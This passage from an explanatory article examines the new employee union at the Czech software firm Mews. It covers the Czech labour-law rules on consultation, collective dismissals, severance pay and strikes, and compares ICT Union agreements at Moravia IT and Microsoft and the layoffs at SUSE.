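The evidence for AI as a motive is more indirect. Mews's leaders blamed AI for the layoffs, and journalists then described the union as a reaction to layoffs caused by AI. Sedlák, more carefully, calls AI the official reason. The founders may still be worried about AI, and their parent union does discuss it. It held a pub meeting on AI in Brno in 2023, and in a May 2025 invitation it asked IT workers whether they were worried about what AI would do to their job security. The Mews founders could easily have borrowed a slogan about AI from the parent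 union if they had wanted one.

The employees may have left AI out because their aims don't depend on it. Someone who loses her job needs notice, severance pay and an explanation, whether the cause was an AI agent, an acquisition or nervous investors. A union that built its case on AI would have to argue with Valtr about what the technology can do. The union avoids that argument by asking for a say in all reorganisations.

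### What is still unknown

- **The number of members.** According to the labour ministry, a union can act at an employer once three of its members have an employment contract there. The Mews union could have three members or several hundred. Valtr spoke only of some of his colleagues. The number matters because management has more reason to compromise with a union that many of its staff have joined.
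- **Who they are.** The members could be programmers, support staff or accountants. HN's headline is about well-paid programmers, but there is no public evidence that they are the majority at Mews.
- **The representatives.** Neither the ICT Union's notice nor Lupa's article names any. They may have good reason for caution: the ICT Union says that Dell's Slovak subsidiary illegally fired the chairman of its union. Management will need to know whom it is negotiating with, but the public doesn't.
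- **Whether bargaining has begun.** The founders want talks, but neither side has announced a first meeting or a draft agreement. By the end of November the ICT Union had added no further news about Mews to its statements or its events calendar. There was still no announcement of talks when HN published Matějková's article on 7 December.

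## What can the union do about layoffs under Czech law?

The union can make Mews explain a planned layoff in advance and discuss alternatives, but it can't stop the layoff. If the union proposes a collective agreement, Mews has to negotiate but doesn't have to accept the terms. An agreement is still the union's best hope of helping people who lose their jobs, mainly because it can raise their severance pay.

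Most of the rules are in the Labour Code (Act No. 262/2006) and the Collective Bargaining Act (No. 2/1991). Parliament amended the Labour Code in 2025 to make employment more flexible. The changes took effect on 1 June that year (Štang, Dlouhý and Bajura, 2025, *Flexi Amendment of the Labour Code*), and some affect people facing redundancy.

### How a union gets its rights

To act at an employer, a union needs statutes that allow it and three members with employment contracts there. Contractors don't count towards the three. Neither do people on *dohody*, the lighter Czech work agreements that employers use for small or occasional jobs, according to MPSV, the labour ministry.

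The union's rights begin the day after it tells the employer it meets these conditions. In a case on the legal site epravo.cz, a union's letter reached a company on 2 November 2017, so the union claimed rights from 3 November. The company replied seven months later that it doubted the union's standing. The union sued in October 2018, and the appeal court did not rule until June 2022. The company then lost a further appeal, but by then the union had spent more than four years arguing about whether it could act at the company.

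The 2025 amendment provides a quicker way to settle a common argument over whether a union has enough members. If the employer asks, the union must prove that it does. If it can't or won't do so another way, it must cooperate with a notary whom the employer arranges and pays for, as Taylor Wessing's *The Labour Code flexi amendment and obstacles to work* (2025) explains. The notary can presumably confirm the number without giving the employer any names, which matters to people who want to keep their membership private. The ICT Union tells them that an employer isn't allowed to ask about it.

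According to Stránský's *Oprávnění odborových organizací a dalších zástupců zaměstnanců*, the employer must also give employee representatives what they need to do their job, including a room and equipment, at its own expense.

### Information and consultation

The Labour Code distinguishes between informing a union and consulting it. To inform the union, an employer must give it enough facts to understand the situation and form an opinion. To consult it, the employer must exchange views with it early enough to take its opinion into account, aim to reach agreement, and give a reasoned answer.

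If Mews wrote to the union that it would merge two product teams in May, it would be informing the union. To consult it, Mews would also have to hear the union's case for keeping both teams and reply with reasons before merging them.

Employers must inform staff about matters such as the company's finances and likely future, and consult them on planned reorganisations and measures that affect jobs. Where there is no union or other employee representative, the employer must inform and consult employees directly. An employer with a union must also consult it on further subjects, including changes in how the company organises work, the amount and pace of work, the systems for pay and appraisal, and training.

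Even if nobody was about to lose a job, the union could therefore ask Mews to discuss a plan to give every team AI agents. The Code does not mention AI in these lists, and Mews could argue that it was only choosing software. But its leaders have said publicly that AI changes who does what, which makes that argument harder to defend.

Individual contracts provide some protection too. Under MPSV's *Zákon č. 262/2006 Sb., zákoník práce* (2006), a contract must state the kind of work, and the employer generally needs the employee's consent to change it. If an employee's contract covers only design work, Mews can't simply order her to become a product builder who also writes code. But it can abolish her design job and make her redundant.

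The weakness of consultation is that, under section 19 of the Code, a court can't declare a dismissal invalid only because the employer didn't consult. Labour inspectors can fine the employer, but the employee still loses her job.

Unions may soon get better information about pay. Since June 2025, employers have not been allowed to stop employees from disclosing their pay. A draft law in AMSP's *Zákon, kterým se mění zákon č. 262/2006 Sb., zákoník práce* (2026) would also require employers that must report on their gender pay gap to discuss the report with the union before sending it to the ministry.

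### What counts as redundancy

An employer needs a legal reason to dismiss someone. Redundancy qualifies if it follows from a decision to change the company's tasks or technical equipment, to cut staff for efficiency, or to reorganise in some other way. According to the law firm ARROWS, the employer must be able to prove that this decision made the particular employee redundant.

Whether AI caused the Mews layoffs would therefore matter much less in court than in the press. A decision to run the company with fewer people would be sufficient grounds, and Mews would not have to prove that an AI agent had taken over anyone's work. Czech courts don't judge whether a reorganisation was wise.

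Rehiring is a bigger legal risk for the employer. ARROWS warns that a dismissal notice is invalid if the company immediately hires somebody else for the same job. The union can help detect this because employers must report new hires to it at agreed intervals. At Mews, the hard cases would be developers laid off shortly before the company advertised for a product builder. A court would have to decide whether the product builder job was the same work under a new name.

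The employee has to bring such a case within two months of the day her job was due to end. The union can't sue in its own name, but she may get advice from its lawyer.

### Collective dismissals

Extra duties apply when an employer plans to make many people redundant within 30 days. Eurofound's *Definition of collective dismissal* (2015) gives the thresholds:

- at least 10 people, if the employer has 20 to 100 employees;
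- at least 10 percent of the staff, if it has 101 to 300;
- at least 30 people, if it has 301 or more.

Once at least five people are losing their jobs in this way, those who sign an agreement to leave for the same reason also count toward the threshold, so a company can't stay below it just by persuading most people to sign.

The employer then has to go through these steps:

1. At least 30 days before it gives anyone notice, it tells the union in writing why it wants to cut jobs, how many and which kinds of jobs are involved, when it will cut them, how it will choose people and what severance it will pay.
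2. It starts talks with the union on how to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects, for example by moving people to other jobs.
3. It informs the regional Labour Office in writing, as Eurofound's *Public authorities information and consultation on dismissals* (2015) explains, and gives the union a copy.
4. After the talks, it sends the office a second report with its decision and the results of the talks. The union gets a copy of this too and can send the office its own comments.

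The 30 days are a minimum. epravo.cz's *Hromadné propouštění zaměstnanců* says the employer must inform the union "in time", while the dismissals are still only an intention, and how early this is depends on the circumstances. A board that approves a list of names before talking to the union has probably started the talks too late, even if it then waits 30 days.

Unlike ordinary consultation, the second report affects when jobs can end. A dismissed employee's job can't end until 30 days after the report reaches the Labour Office, unless she says she doesn't want the extension, according to MPSV (2018). An employer that delays the report may have to keep paying people for longer.

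If a company has neither a union nor a works council (a body of elected employee representatives), the employer must give the same information to each affected employee, and nobody negotiates for all of them.

### Why the union came too late for July

Mews announced its layoffs on 7 July 2026, and the ICT Union announced the new workplace union on 26 October. Since a union's rights begin only after it notifies the employer, a union founded in October had no right to consultation in July. The employees would have needed to organise by the beginning of June, before Mews had announced any cuts. If the ICT Union had had three members on the Czech payroll and had written to Mews by then, Mews would have had to deal with it over any Czech redundancies in July.

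The number of Czech employees Mews dismissed is not public, but the Czech cuts were probably a collective dismissal. If the Czech company had more than 100 employees and cut 15 percent of them within 30 days, it passed the legal threshold whatever its size. With 200 employees, it would have cut 30 against a threshold of 20, and with 400, it would have cut 60 against a threshold of 30. This assumes that the Czech company cut about the same share of its staff as Mews did overall and that the people who left were employees.

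In that case, Mews had to inform each affected person in writing at least 30 days before giving them notice. People learned of the cuts on 7 July, but the formal notices could have followed in August, so the announcement doesn't show that Mews broke this rule. Someone who received notice on 6 August would have left on 6 October and had until 6 December to challenge the dismissal in court. The new union could still help people in that position find a lawyer.

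### Notice and severance pay

An employee who becomes redundant gets at least two months' notice. The 2025 amendment, *Zákon č. 120/2025 Sb* (Sbírka zákonů, 2025), shortened this in practice by starting the two months on the day the employee receives the notice instead of the first day of the following month.

Under section 67 of the Labour Code, minimum severance pay depends on how long the person has worked for the employer:

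| Length of service | Minimum severance pay |
|---|---|
| Less than one year | One month's average earnings |
| One year or more, but less than two | Two months' |
| Two years or more | Three months' |

An earlier job with the same employer counts towards length of service if the gap was no longer than six months. People who leave by agreement also qualify for severance pay if redundancy is the reason. According to Taylor Wessing, the employer bases severance pay on the last average earnings it calculated while the person still worked there. This average can include bonuses, so it may differ from the basic salary.

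The legal minimum for severance stops rising after two years of employment. An engineer who joined Mews in its early days would be entitled to the same number of months' pay as one who joined in 2024. Higher severance for longer service is an obvious thing for a collective agreement to add.

Longer notice is harder to win through collective bargaining. Under the Code, the employer and the individual employee have to agree to it in writing, and in a redundancy case the period has to be the same for both. A programmer who wanted four months' notice of dismissal would also have to give four months' notice if she quit. A collective agreement can't impose that on her, because any clause that places duties on employees has no effect.

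### Protection for union officers

The employer must discuss every planned dismissal with the union in advance, but it can dismiss most employees, including ordinary union members, even if the union objects. Members of the union's elected bodies have stronger protection, because the employer must ask for the union's consent to dismiss them during their term and for a year afterwards (Dejmková 2013, *K účasti odborové organizace při rozvázání pracovního poměru*).

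When an employer asks the union for consent to dismiss a union officer, the union has 15 days to refuse in writing. If it does nothing, the law treats this as consent. If the employer never asks, the dismissal is invalid, however good the reason, according to MPSV (2018). If the union refuses, a court can still uphold the dismissal when it would be unfair to make the employer keep the officer. An officer whose whole department has closed might lose such a case.

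The protection covers only a few people. ICT Union's *About the DHL ITS Prague Workers Union* describes an executive committee, elected by employees, that deals with the company and forms the negotiating team. If Mews employees elected a similar committee, its members could criticise a reorganisation with less fear for their own jobs. Everyone else would rely on the general ban on discrimination for union membership or activity, which is harder to use because the employer will usually give another reason.

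### From a proposal to a strike

Only a union can sign a collective agreement on behalf of employees. Bargaining starts when one side sends the other a written proposal. The other side has seven working days to reply, unless the two sides agree otherwise, and must comment on the parts it rejects. They must then negotiate.

If the talks fail, the two sides can choose a mediator. If they can't agree on one, either side can ask the ministry to appoint one once 60 days have passed since the proposal. The mediator has 15 days to suggest a solution in writing, and mediation counts as failed if there is no settlement after 20 days, according to Masaryk University's *Kolektivní pracovní právo*. Neither side has to accept the mediator's suggestion.

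They can then go to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. According to a lecture at Masaryk University, the arbitrator has to stay within the two sides' final offers, and the decision becomes the collective agreement as soon as the parties receive it. The ministry pays for the arbitration. Except in workplaces where strikes are illegal, both sides have to ask for arbitration when the dispute is about a new agreement, so Mews could refuse.

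The union's remaining option is a strike. At least half of the employees the agreement would cover have to vote, and two thirds of those voting have to be in favour. At an employer with 400 staff, at least 200 would have to vote, and if exactly 200 did, 134 would have to support the strike. Strikers lose their pay. A union with three members can make an employer negotiate, but it has little means of putting pressure on the employer.

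If the Mews union sent a proposal on 4 January 2027 and the two sides couldn't agree on a mediator, the ministry could appoint one from 5 March. Mediation could fail by about 25 March, and a strike could follow once the employees had voted and the union had given the company the required warning. But the two sides would probably keep talking longer, as Microsoft and its union did.

The law is less clear on strikes against layoffs. According to a Czech government paper, the Collective Bargaining Act covers only strikes over the conclusion of a collective agreement. The constitution protects the right to strike, but Parliament has never passed general rules for other kinds of strikes, so their limits depend on the courts. The union therefore has its clearest legal leverage while it is negotiating an agreement, which may not be when Mews is cutting jobs.

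Either side can end a collective agreement by giving notice, but no earlier than six months after it takes effect, and the notice period is at least another six months. Talks on a new agreement must begin at least 60 days before the current one expires, according to MPSV.

In principle, Mews could also be bound by an agreement it never signed. Under MPSV's *Zákon č. 2/1991 Sb., o kolektivním vyjednávání* (1991), the ministry can extend a higher-level agreement to other employers in the same industry if both parties to it ask. But this would first require an association of IT employers willing to sign such an agreement.

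### An invented example

The company, the dates and the agreement in this example are invented. An employer with 400 Czech staff wants to cut 60 jobs in a month, and plans to give all 60 people notice on 1 October. One of them is a programmer with three years' service and a salary of 120,000 crowns a month. Her average earnings are the same as her salary.

Sixty dismissals is above the threshold of 30, so this is a collective dismissal. If there is no union, the company must write to each of the 60 people by 1 September. The programmer learns the reasons and how the company chose people, but she has to argue her case alone. She receives her notice on 1 October and her job ends on 1 December. She earns 240,000 crowns during the notice period and gets another 360,000 in severance pay. Before the 2025 amendment, her notice period would have run until 31 December, and she would have earned roughly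 another 120,000 crowns.

The company must also get its second report to the Labour Office by 1 November. If the report arrives on 20 November, the programmer can stay on the payroll until 20 December.

If a union exists, the company has to send it the plans by 1 September and discuss them. The union might find 15 people who would like to leave and suggest retraining another 10, so that the company has to dismiss only 35. The programmer might then keep her job. But the company can also listen, give its reasons for refusing and dismiss all 60. She would then get the same money as without a union. If she sits on the union's committee, the company also needs the union's consent to dismiss her.

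Suppose the union has signed a collective agreement that gives employees with at least three years' service two extra months of severance pay and requires 60 days' warning of a collective dismissal instead of 30.

| | No union | Union only | Union and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the plans in advance | Each affected employee | The union | The union |
| Minimum warning before notices | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
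| Can they block the cuts? | No | No | No |
| Programmer's pay during notice | 240,000 crowns | 240,000 crowns | 240,000 crowns |
| Programmer's severance pay | 360,000 crowns | 360,000 crowns | 600,000 crowns |
| Total before tax | 600,000 crowns | 600,000 crowns | 840,000 crowns |

The agreement also makes the layoff more expensive. If all 60 people qualified and earned an average of 90,000 crowns a month, the extra severance would cost the company 10.8 million crowns. That might persuade it to cut fewer jobs or look harder for volunteers.

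Severance is particularly important to well-paid staff because unemployment benefit is capped at 80 percent of the national average wage. At the 2024 average, the cap would be about 37,000 crowns a month, less than a third of what the programmer earned.

### What the Mews union still has to win

Czech law already covers much of the list the union's founders gave to Lupa, but often in a weaker form than they may want.

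| Aim | What the law already provides | What the union has to bargain for |
|---|---|---|
| A collective agreement | Mews must reply to a proposal and negotiate | Mews's signature and every term |
| Talks with the company's leaders | Consultation on the subjects in the Labour Code | Regular dates, senior participants and deadlines for answers |
| A support community | Freedom to organise, with a room and equipment | Anything more, such as time for meetings during work |
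| Contact with colleagues abroad | No permission needed | Practical help from Mews, such as travel costs |
| A say before decisions about people | Consultation before reorganisations and dismissals | Earlier warning, or a promise to try retraining first |
| Information on layoffs and other changes | Most of it, with a right to comment | More detail and a wider range of subjects |

The union could use the rights in the middle column as soon as it had notified Mews, without waiting for a collective agreement. For example, it could ask now whether management was planning further changes to the organisation of work.

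### Colleagues abroad and the EU's AI rules

Mews's Dutch employees may have stronger rights than the Czech union. In the Netherlands, a company with at least 50 staff must set up a works council, which has a right to advise management before major decisions, including large job cuts. If management ignores the advice, it has to wait a month before going ahead, and the council can challenge the decision in a special chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. If the Amsterdam office has a works council, the Czech union could learn about a company-wide reorganisation from it, but the council can't act for Czech staff.

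An EU directive also provides for European Works Councils, through which multinational companies inform and consult their staff about matters that affect more than one country. A company qualifies if it has at least 1,000 employees in the participating European countries, including at least 150 in each of two countries. Employees have to request a council unless management sets one up itself.

Mews may be too small for the directive to apply. It had about 1,350 staff worldwide before July and probably fewer than 1,200 afterwards, and staff in countries such as the United States and Britain don't count. But the directive uses the average over the previous two years, so the July cuts would only gradually reduce the figure. The union would need to ask Mews for a breakdown by country.

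The EU's AI Act separately requires employers to tell employees and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system on them at work. These include systems that help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, or that monitor and evaluate performance. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" package moves the date to 2 December 2027.

Even then, the AI Act's duty to inform employees would not cover most of what Mews says it is doing with AI. Mews would have to tell employees if it used AI to rank them for redundancy. But the duty would probably not apply if Mews gave a team an agent that fixed bugs and later decided it needed fewer developers, because the agent works on software and doesn't assess people. For that kind of change, the union would have to rely on its right to consultation under the Czech Labour Code.

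## What have unions in other technology firms won?

The ICT Union's workplace unions have signed two collective agreements, at Moravia IT in 2025 and at Microsoft's Czech subsidiary in 2026. Both set rules for how management and employees deal with each other, and the Microsoft agreement also raises severance pay. Neither seems to limit the use of AI, and none of the unions has announced that it prevented a layoff. Going by this record, the Mews employees can hope for better terms when the company cuts jobs, but they will probably need more than a year to get an agreement.

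### The early petitions

Before it had any agreements, the ICT Union campaigned mostly through petitions. The first, during the pandemic, was about working from home. *VÝZVA*, an open letter from the same period by an initiative of IT workers called Práce na drátě ("Work on Wire"), gives an idea of what people in the sector wanted. It asked for suitable equipment and a lump sum for home-working costs, backdated to March 2020. It also asked that people be able to choose between home and office and be left alone outside working hours. The letter was meant to put pressure on the government and on ABSL, an association of employers in business services.

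Workers complained in ICT Union's *Petition for Transparent Communication and Protection of Employee Benefits for ICT Workers* (2023) that employers were quietly cutting extra sick days, flexible hours and bonuses. They asked to be present when companies decided on reorganisations and changes to people's jobs. The founders of the Mews union asked for much the same three years later. ICT Union's *Remote work is legitimate work!* (2024) called on employers to let people choose where they work.

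The union planned to send both petitions to large employers, including Microsoft and IBM, once 1,000 people had signed. Its list of statements up to November 2026 doesn't mention either petition reaching that number. Even a successful petition would have put little pressure on the companies, since they could ignore it, but the law obliges an employer to answer a union that proposes a collective agreement.

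Two campaigns about legislation went better. In August 2023 the ICT Union started one for pay transparency, and since June 2025 Czech employers have not been allowed to stop people from disclosing their pay. In March 2024 it backed a petition by the ČMKOS confederation against a proposal to let employers dismiss people without giving a reason, and employers still need a reason. The union was a small participant in both debates, so it probably deserves only a little of the credit.

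### How employers have reacted

ICT Union's complaint about intimidation comes from its *Petition for meaningful social dialogue* (2024), which asked employers to commit to regular communication with unions. The petition names no company and describes no incident, so it is weak evidence of how Czech technology firms behave. The most specific case the union has publicised is in Slovakia, where it says Dell's subsidiary fired the union's chairman and cut the jobs of other board members at a much higher rate than those of its other employees. The union says the Slovak Labour Office had objected to the chairman's dismissal.

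Employers have said little in public about their dealings with the ICT Union, and Valtr's welcome to the Mews union is one of the few examples. Microsoft has described its general approach to unions, promising to stay neutral if workers try to unionise, according to the headline of *Microsoft Will Be Neutral if Workers Try to Unionize in AI Era*, published by SHRM, an American association of personnel managers. Microsoft's *Transforming into an AI-first Frontier Firm in partnership with our works councils* (2026) covers the company's own use of AI. Microsoft writes about its works councils with pride and is a fairly favourable place for a union, so the agreement there doesn't show that Mews would sign one too.

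Red Hat's employees have had a harder time getting information. The Red Hat Czech Workers Union calls its founding "an urgent and necessary step" and says that decisions at the company often lack transparency. The dismissal of the Chinese engineering team in April 2026 supports this complaint. According to Solidaires Informatique's *RED HAT UNIONS AGAINST LAY OFFS* (2026), a joint statement by the company's EU unions, Red Hat justified the decision internally as part of its "location strategy". Some European employees woke up to find they no longer had a manager. Nobody seems to have warned the European unions, although the decision directly affected people they represent.

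### Moravia IT: the first agreement

Moravia IT is a language-services company in Brno that belongs to the British group RWS. Its employees founded their union in October 2023 and had a collective agreement in February 2025, 16 months later. One member told the ICT Union she was pleasantly surprised at how quickly it happened.

It is hard to tell how much the agreement changed, because the union's summary gives no amounts. The union promises a more stable and fair workplace, stronger protection of employees' rights, and benefits beyond the legal minimum. "Additional benefits" could mean one extra day of holiday or several extra months of severance pay.

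According to the summary, the agreement includes guidelines for cooperation between management and staff and a structured process for regular dialogue between employees and the company's leaders. The founders of the Mews union want something similar, so at least one of their aims has a precedent in a Czech technology firm.

UNI Europa's *Czech tech workers reach a breakthrough collective agreement* gives no figures either. UNI Europa is the European branch of UNI Global Union, the federation the ICT Union is linked to, so it isn't an independent judge of whether the agreement was a breakthrough. UNI Europa does mention that the workers had support from COZZ, the federation's organising centre for the region, a practical advantage that the Mews employees may share.

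### Microsoft: more money for people who lose their jobs

The union at Microsoft's Czech subsidiary went public in July 2024 and presented a draft agreement at the end of 2025. Müllerová dates the deal to the end of August 2026, but the ICT Union announced on 19 August that the two sides had signed.

The nine months of talks were only the last part of a 25-month process. For more than a year before them, the union recruited members, helped employees and worked out what to ask for. If the Mews union needs as long as its counterparts at Moravia IT and Microsoft, it will have an agreement between February and November 2028. It could be faster because it can borrow clauses from their agreements.

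The most important gain at Microsoft is a "significant increase" in severance pay above the legal minimum, but the union has not published the amount.

Müllerová reports that the higher severance also went to people Microsoft made redundant in July and August, before the agreement existed. She calls this unique. Microsoft had no obvious legal duty to pay them more, so the union must have won the extra money in the talks.

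The Mews employees who lost their jobs in July 2026 probably won't get the same. At Microsoft, the union had already been negotiating for months when the layoffs came, so the deal could also cover the people laid off. At Mews, many of those laid off had probably left before the union announced itself. The union could still ask Mews to pay them, but the company would have little reason to agree.

Microsoft will also contribute to employees' pensions, as most Czech employers with a collective agreement do. Pay rises and extra holiday are even more common in these agreements, but the union's list of the main terms at Microsoft includes neither.

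Several of the other terms help the union itself. It gets access to more of the company's communication channels, and its representatives will hold regular sessions for new employees. Turnover in IT is high, so a union that couldn't reach newcomers would soon shrink.

Finally, the agreement repeats many rights that are already in the Labour Code. This gives employees who don't speak Czech an explanation of their rights in English. It also means that if Parliament weakened one of those rights, Microsoft would still have to honour the original right for as long as the agreement lasts. For example, if the agreement includes the legal minimum of three months' severance and Parliament cut the minimum to two, Microsoft's employees would still get three.

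Before the deal, the Microsoft Workers Union said it wanted job security, protection for existing benefits and a part in decisions. The published terms give people more money if they lose their jobs but do not guarantee their jobs.

Nearly all of this information comes from the ICT Union or from Müllerová, who writes as one of its members, and both have an interest in presenting the deal as a victory. The reported terms are probably accurate, since Microsoft's employees could easily notice a false one. Words such as "significant" deserve more caution, at least until someone publishes the figures.

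### The other workplaces

The ICT Union has announced two agreements in five years of work, which is a modest total. It has announced none at Infosys, DHL ITS, Red Hat, Expedia, Vendavo or SUSE. It celebrated the two it reached, so it would probably have announced any others.

| Workplace | When the union was founded or announced | Collective agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Moravia IT | October 2023 | February 2025 |
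| Expedia | April 2024 | None announced |
| Microsoft | July 2024 | August 2026 |
| Infosys | November 2024 | None announced |
| DHL ITS | June 2025 | None announced |
| SUSE | April 2026 | None announced |
| Mews | October 2026 | None announced |
| Red Hat, Vendavo | Date unclear | None announced |

The SUSE and Mews unions are too new to count as failures. Moravia IT's union took 16 months to sign an agreement, and of the five unions in the table that have had at least that long, two have signed. Anger about layoffs may help to start a union, but it doesn't guarantee an agreement. The Expedia union's members organised after layoffs and the ICT Union described them as very motivated, yet the union has gone more than two and a half years without announcing an agreement.

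Unions without an agreement can still help their members. At DHL ITS, for instance, the ICT Union promises free advice from a labour lawyer and representation in disputes or layoffs. An employee who suspects her redundancy is unlawful could find this more useful than a pension contribution.

### SUSE: layoffs at a company with a new union

SUSE, a German company known for its version of the Linux operating system, is the closest parallel to Mews. Its Czech employees founded their union in April 2026, before any layoffs. They told colleagues that the company was for sale and that nobody knew what a new owner might do. They wrote on their ICT Union page that it is usually too late to start a union once things go wrong. They had already seen management push through changes to the Prague office without properly addressing local employees' opinions.

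The union was determined not to seem hostile. Its page says that it does not fight and expects to find solutions that suit both sides. (It also assures readers that the union is not an April Fools' joke.)

The layoffs came about seven months later. In early November, SUSE's chief executive, Dirk-Peter van Leeuwen, announced that the company would cut roughly 10 percent of its workforce and said that "automation and AI" were reducing the need for some roles, according to *SUSE To Cut One In Ten Employees Because of AI* (2026) on the technology news site Slashdot. Slashdot puts the workforce at 1,900 and Sedlák's *V Česku propouští další velká softwarová společnost* puts it at about 2,400, so the cut would be 190 to 240 jobs.

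As at Mews, the layoffs at SUSE may have another explanation. Sedlák reports that they could be connected with the company's planned sale, since lower costs make a company more attractive to buyers. SUSE belongs to the investment firm EQT, whose growth fund led the January investment in Mews.

SUSE had 181 Czech employees in September. Sedlák's unnamed sources say 14 of them are leaving so far, 13 involuntarily. The company had first offered people the chance to leave voluntarily, but few accepted.

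The union told Lupa that SUSE had not met all its duties under the Labour Code, especially the duty to consult. It gave no details, and Sedlák's article includes no reply from SUSE, so it is impossible to say who is right.

The argument seems to be about whether the layoffs count as a collective dismissal, which at an employer with 181 staff starts at 19 people within 30 days. If SUSE stays at 14, the stricter procedure doesn't apply. SUSE would still have to consult the union, but failing to do so would not by itself get the 13 people their jobs back.

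Unlike the Mews employees in July, the SUSE employees had a union in place before the layoffs. According to the union, that wasn't enough to secure proper consultation. They also had no agreement that would have raised their severance pay. Microsoft's employees got more money in a similar situation, which suggests that an agreement, or at least advanced talks on one, helps employees much more than a union alone. But these are only two cases, and Microsoft can afford to be generous.

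### Does any agreement limit the use of AI?

The two Czech agreements probably don't cover AI. Neither summary mentions it, and a union that had won the first AI clause in Czech IT would have wanted to publicise it. The ICT Union did call AI and its effect on workers a "qualitatively different challenge" from those that earlier unions faced, in its May Day statement for 2025. The SUSE union lists the use of AI at work as one of its four topics for negotiation, along with pay transparency, office space and benefits, but it has not said what rules on AI it wants.

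ZeniMax Workers United represents staff at an American video game company that Microsoft owns. In December 2023, during talks on their first contract, the union and Microsoft agreed that the company must notify the union when its use of AI may affect members' work, and bargain over the effects if the union asks. They reached a tentative deal on the whole contract in 2025. *Microsoft Game Workers Reach Groundbreaking Union Agreement* (Kumaresan, 2026) lists a pay rise, job protection and recognition among its terms, and describes the deal as a first for a major American game studio.

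The AI terms don't ban anything. If Mews had signed similar terms and wanted to give a team of ten developers an agent that fixes bugs, it would have to tell the union. The union could ask for training, limits on workload, or a promise that nobody on the team would lose their job for a year. Mews could refuse all three and introduce the agent anyway, but the discussion would take place when the agent arrived, rather than a year later when the company decided it needed only seven developers.

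A clause that mentions AI by name would be an improvement for the Mews union. It would rule out the argument that a new agent is only a choice of software, and it would fill the gap that the EU's AI Act leaves for agents that work on code.

The other example is from Australia, where Microsoft and the Australian Council of Trade Unions signed a framework agreement about AI at work. According to the encyclopedia article *Microsoft and unions*, it gives workers a part in how AI is designed and used. Employees who help to design a system can influence it earlier than those who are only told about it. However, the agreement is voluntary, so it is a weaker guarantee than a binding contract.

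The founders of the Mews union have not publicly asked for an AI clause. If they want one, they could point out that Microsoft, a far larger seller of AI than Mews, has accepted such terms elsewhere. Valtr might find these terms easy to accept, since a duty to notify and negotiate would not stop him from reorganising the company around AI.

### Can bargaining change the decision itself?

So far, the ICT Union's agreements have affected the cost of redundancy and how management communicates with employees. There is no public evidence that any of its workplace unions has persuaded a company to cancel or reduce a layoff. Microsoft went ahead with its cuts in July and August while negotiating with the union, then paid more to the people who left.

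Czech unions outside the technology sector have achieved more. In 2026 the State Veterinary Administration planned to cut 6 percent of its jobs, including some in management. The unions declared on 12 March that they were prepared to strike, and after negotiations on 15 May the employer confirmed it would drop the cut. WageIndicator's *Czechia* (2026) reports that the deal, which the Ministry of Agriculture also joined, preserved the administration's regional structure too.

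The union at Mews would have a much harder time, because the company answers to investors and could move work to another country. The veterinary service is a public body, and a minister can decide to keep paying for it. The veterinary workers also had the ČMKOS confederation directly involved in their dispute and could credibly threaten to strike.

A strike would be expensive for members of a small union at Mews. Red Hat's workplace union keeps 40 percent of its members' fees, and the rest goes to the ICT Union and OSPPP. On the same terms, a Mews union with 50 members who each paid 340 crowns a month would keep 6,800 crowns a month. Fifty people on the average IT wage would lose almost 200,000 crowns in pay for each day on strike, and they would bear nearly all of that loss themselves unless a larger union helped them.

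Higher severance pay could still influence decisions indirectly, because it makes each redundancy more expensive. A company might then cut fewer jobs or try harder to retrain people. But an international company might instead cut the same number of jobs overall, with more of them in countries where layoffs are cheaper. The Microsoft case doesn't yet show which will happen, since the company chose whom to dismiss in July and August before the agreement was in force. The next round of layoffs at its Czech subsidiary will be a better test.

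## Are Czech programmers turning to unions because of AI, and will more firms follow?

More Czech IT workers will probably found unions. Employees of the software firm Pipedrive announced one two weeks after those at Mews did. Layoffs explain these two unions better than a general fear of AI does, although employers increasingly cite AI as the reason for layoffs. Most of the ICT Union's workplace unions predate the Mews layoffs. Programmers have more reason to worry than they did a few years ago, but the Czech figures don't show a panic.

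### What HN claimed

The headline of Vlková's article in HN on 9 November 2026 describes generously paid programmers founding unions as "better proof of panic among IT people over AI" (in translation). After mentioning the new union at Mews, Vlková writes in a single sentence that, according to HN's information, others will follow.

Before the pandemic, IT workers earned above-average pay and were considered indispensable. Vlková writes that AI has since replaced some of them, while others are getting used to mainly managing AI agents. According to a photo caption, employees are founding unions because IT is no longer a safe harbour.

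To support the statement that AI has replaced people, Vlková links to an HN poll of technology executives, which Mareš (2026) published in July in *Ze 13 zájemců na jednu pozici je nyní 32*. One respondent, Hubert Palán, is the founder and chief executive of Productboard, which makes software for product managers. He says that AI is no longer about replacing people but about getting from an idea to a finished solution much faster, and that his developers have become roughly twice as productive. He is only one respondent, and Productboard has publicly linked layoffs to AI.

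For the second claim, Vlková names no firm and no source in the free part of the article. The source may have been a union organiser, since organisers know where employees are preparing to go public and want people to expect more unions, but this is a guess. Whoever made the claim, it is hard to get wrong, because it gives no number or deadline and three employees are enough to found a union that can act at a Czech employer.

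### Has anyone followed?

Pipedrive was the first firm to follow Mews. The ICT Union announced its union there on 8 November, the day before HN published the prediction that more firms would follow. HN still counted nine technology firms with unions and called Mews the newest.

One more firm may have a union. Lupa reported that employees of another large IT firm that was laying people off had founded one "in record time". The firm is probably Pipedrive, since Sedlák still described Mews as the latest case when he wrote about the layoffs at SUSE in early November.

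Pipedrive is a weak example of unions spreading because, according to Matějková, the company is closing its Prague office completely. Its Czech employees can use the union to discuss the terms on which they leave, but the union may soon have no one left to represent.

One workplace union may already have disappeared. In May 2025 the ICT Union said it was organising in eight companies. In late September 2026, Domácí Politika's *Odbory ajťáků varují, že práce na IČO přestane být volbou* (2026) also put the number of firms with a workplace union at eight, even though SUSE employees had founded theirs in between. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but Monster, whose American parent became insolvent in 2025, is missing from the later lists. If unions form mainly at firms in trouble, some will disappear along with the jobs.

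The ICT Union gained one workplace union in 2023, three in 2024, one in 2025 and three in 2026, based on the dates they were founded or announced. These counts exclude Red Hat and Vendavo, whose dates are unclear. Two of the 2026 unions came within a fortnight of each other, which may be a sign that unions are starting to form faster. But 2026 has so far only matched 2024, when AI agents were far less capable and layoffs at Expedia had already upset its employees.

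Even ten workplace unions is a small number for the ICT Union, given how many firms employ developers. Alister, a project of the Czech investment fund Miton that tracks the market for IT workers, has data on 320 firms with at least 30 developers each.

### Did AI bring people to the older unions?

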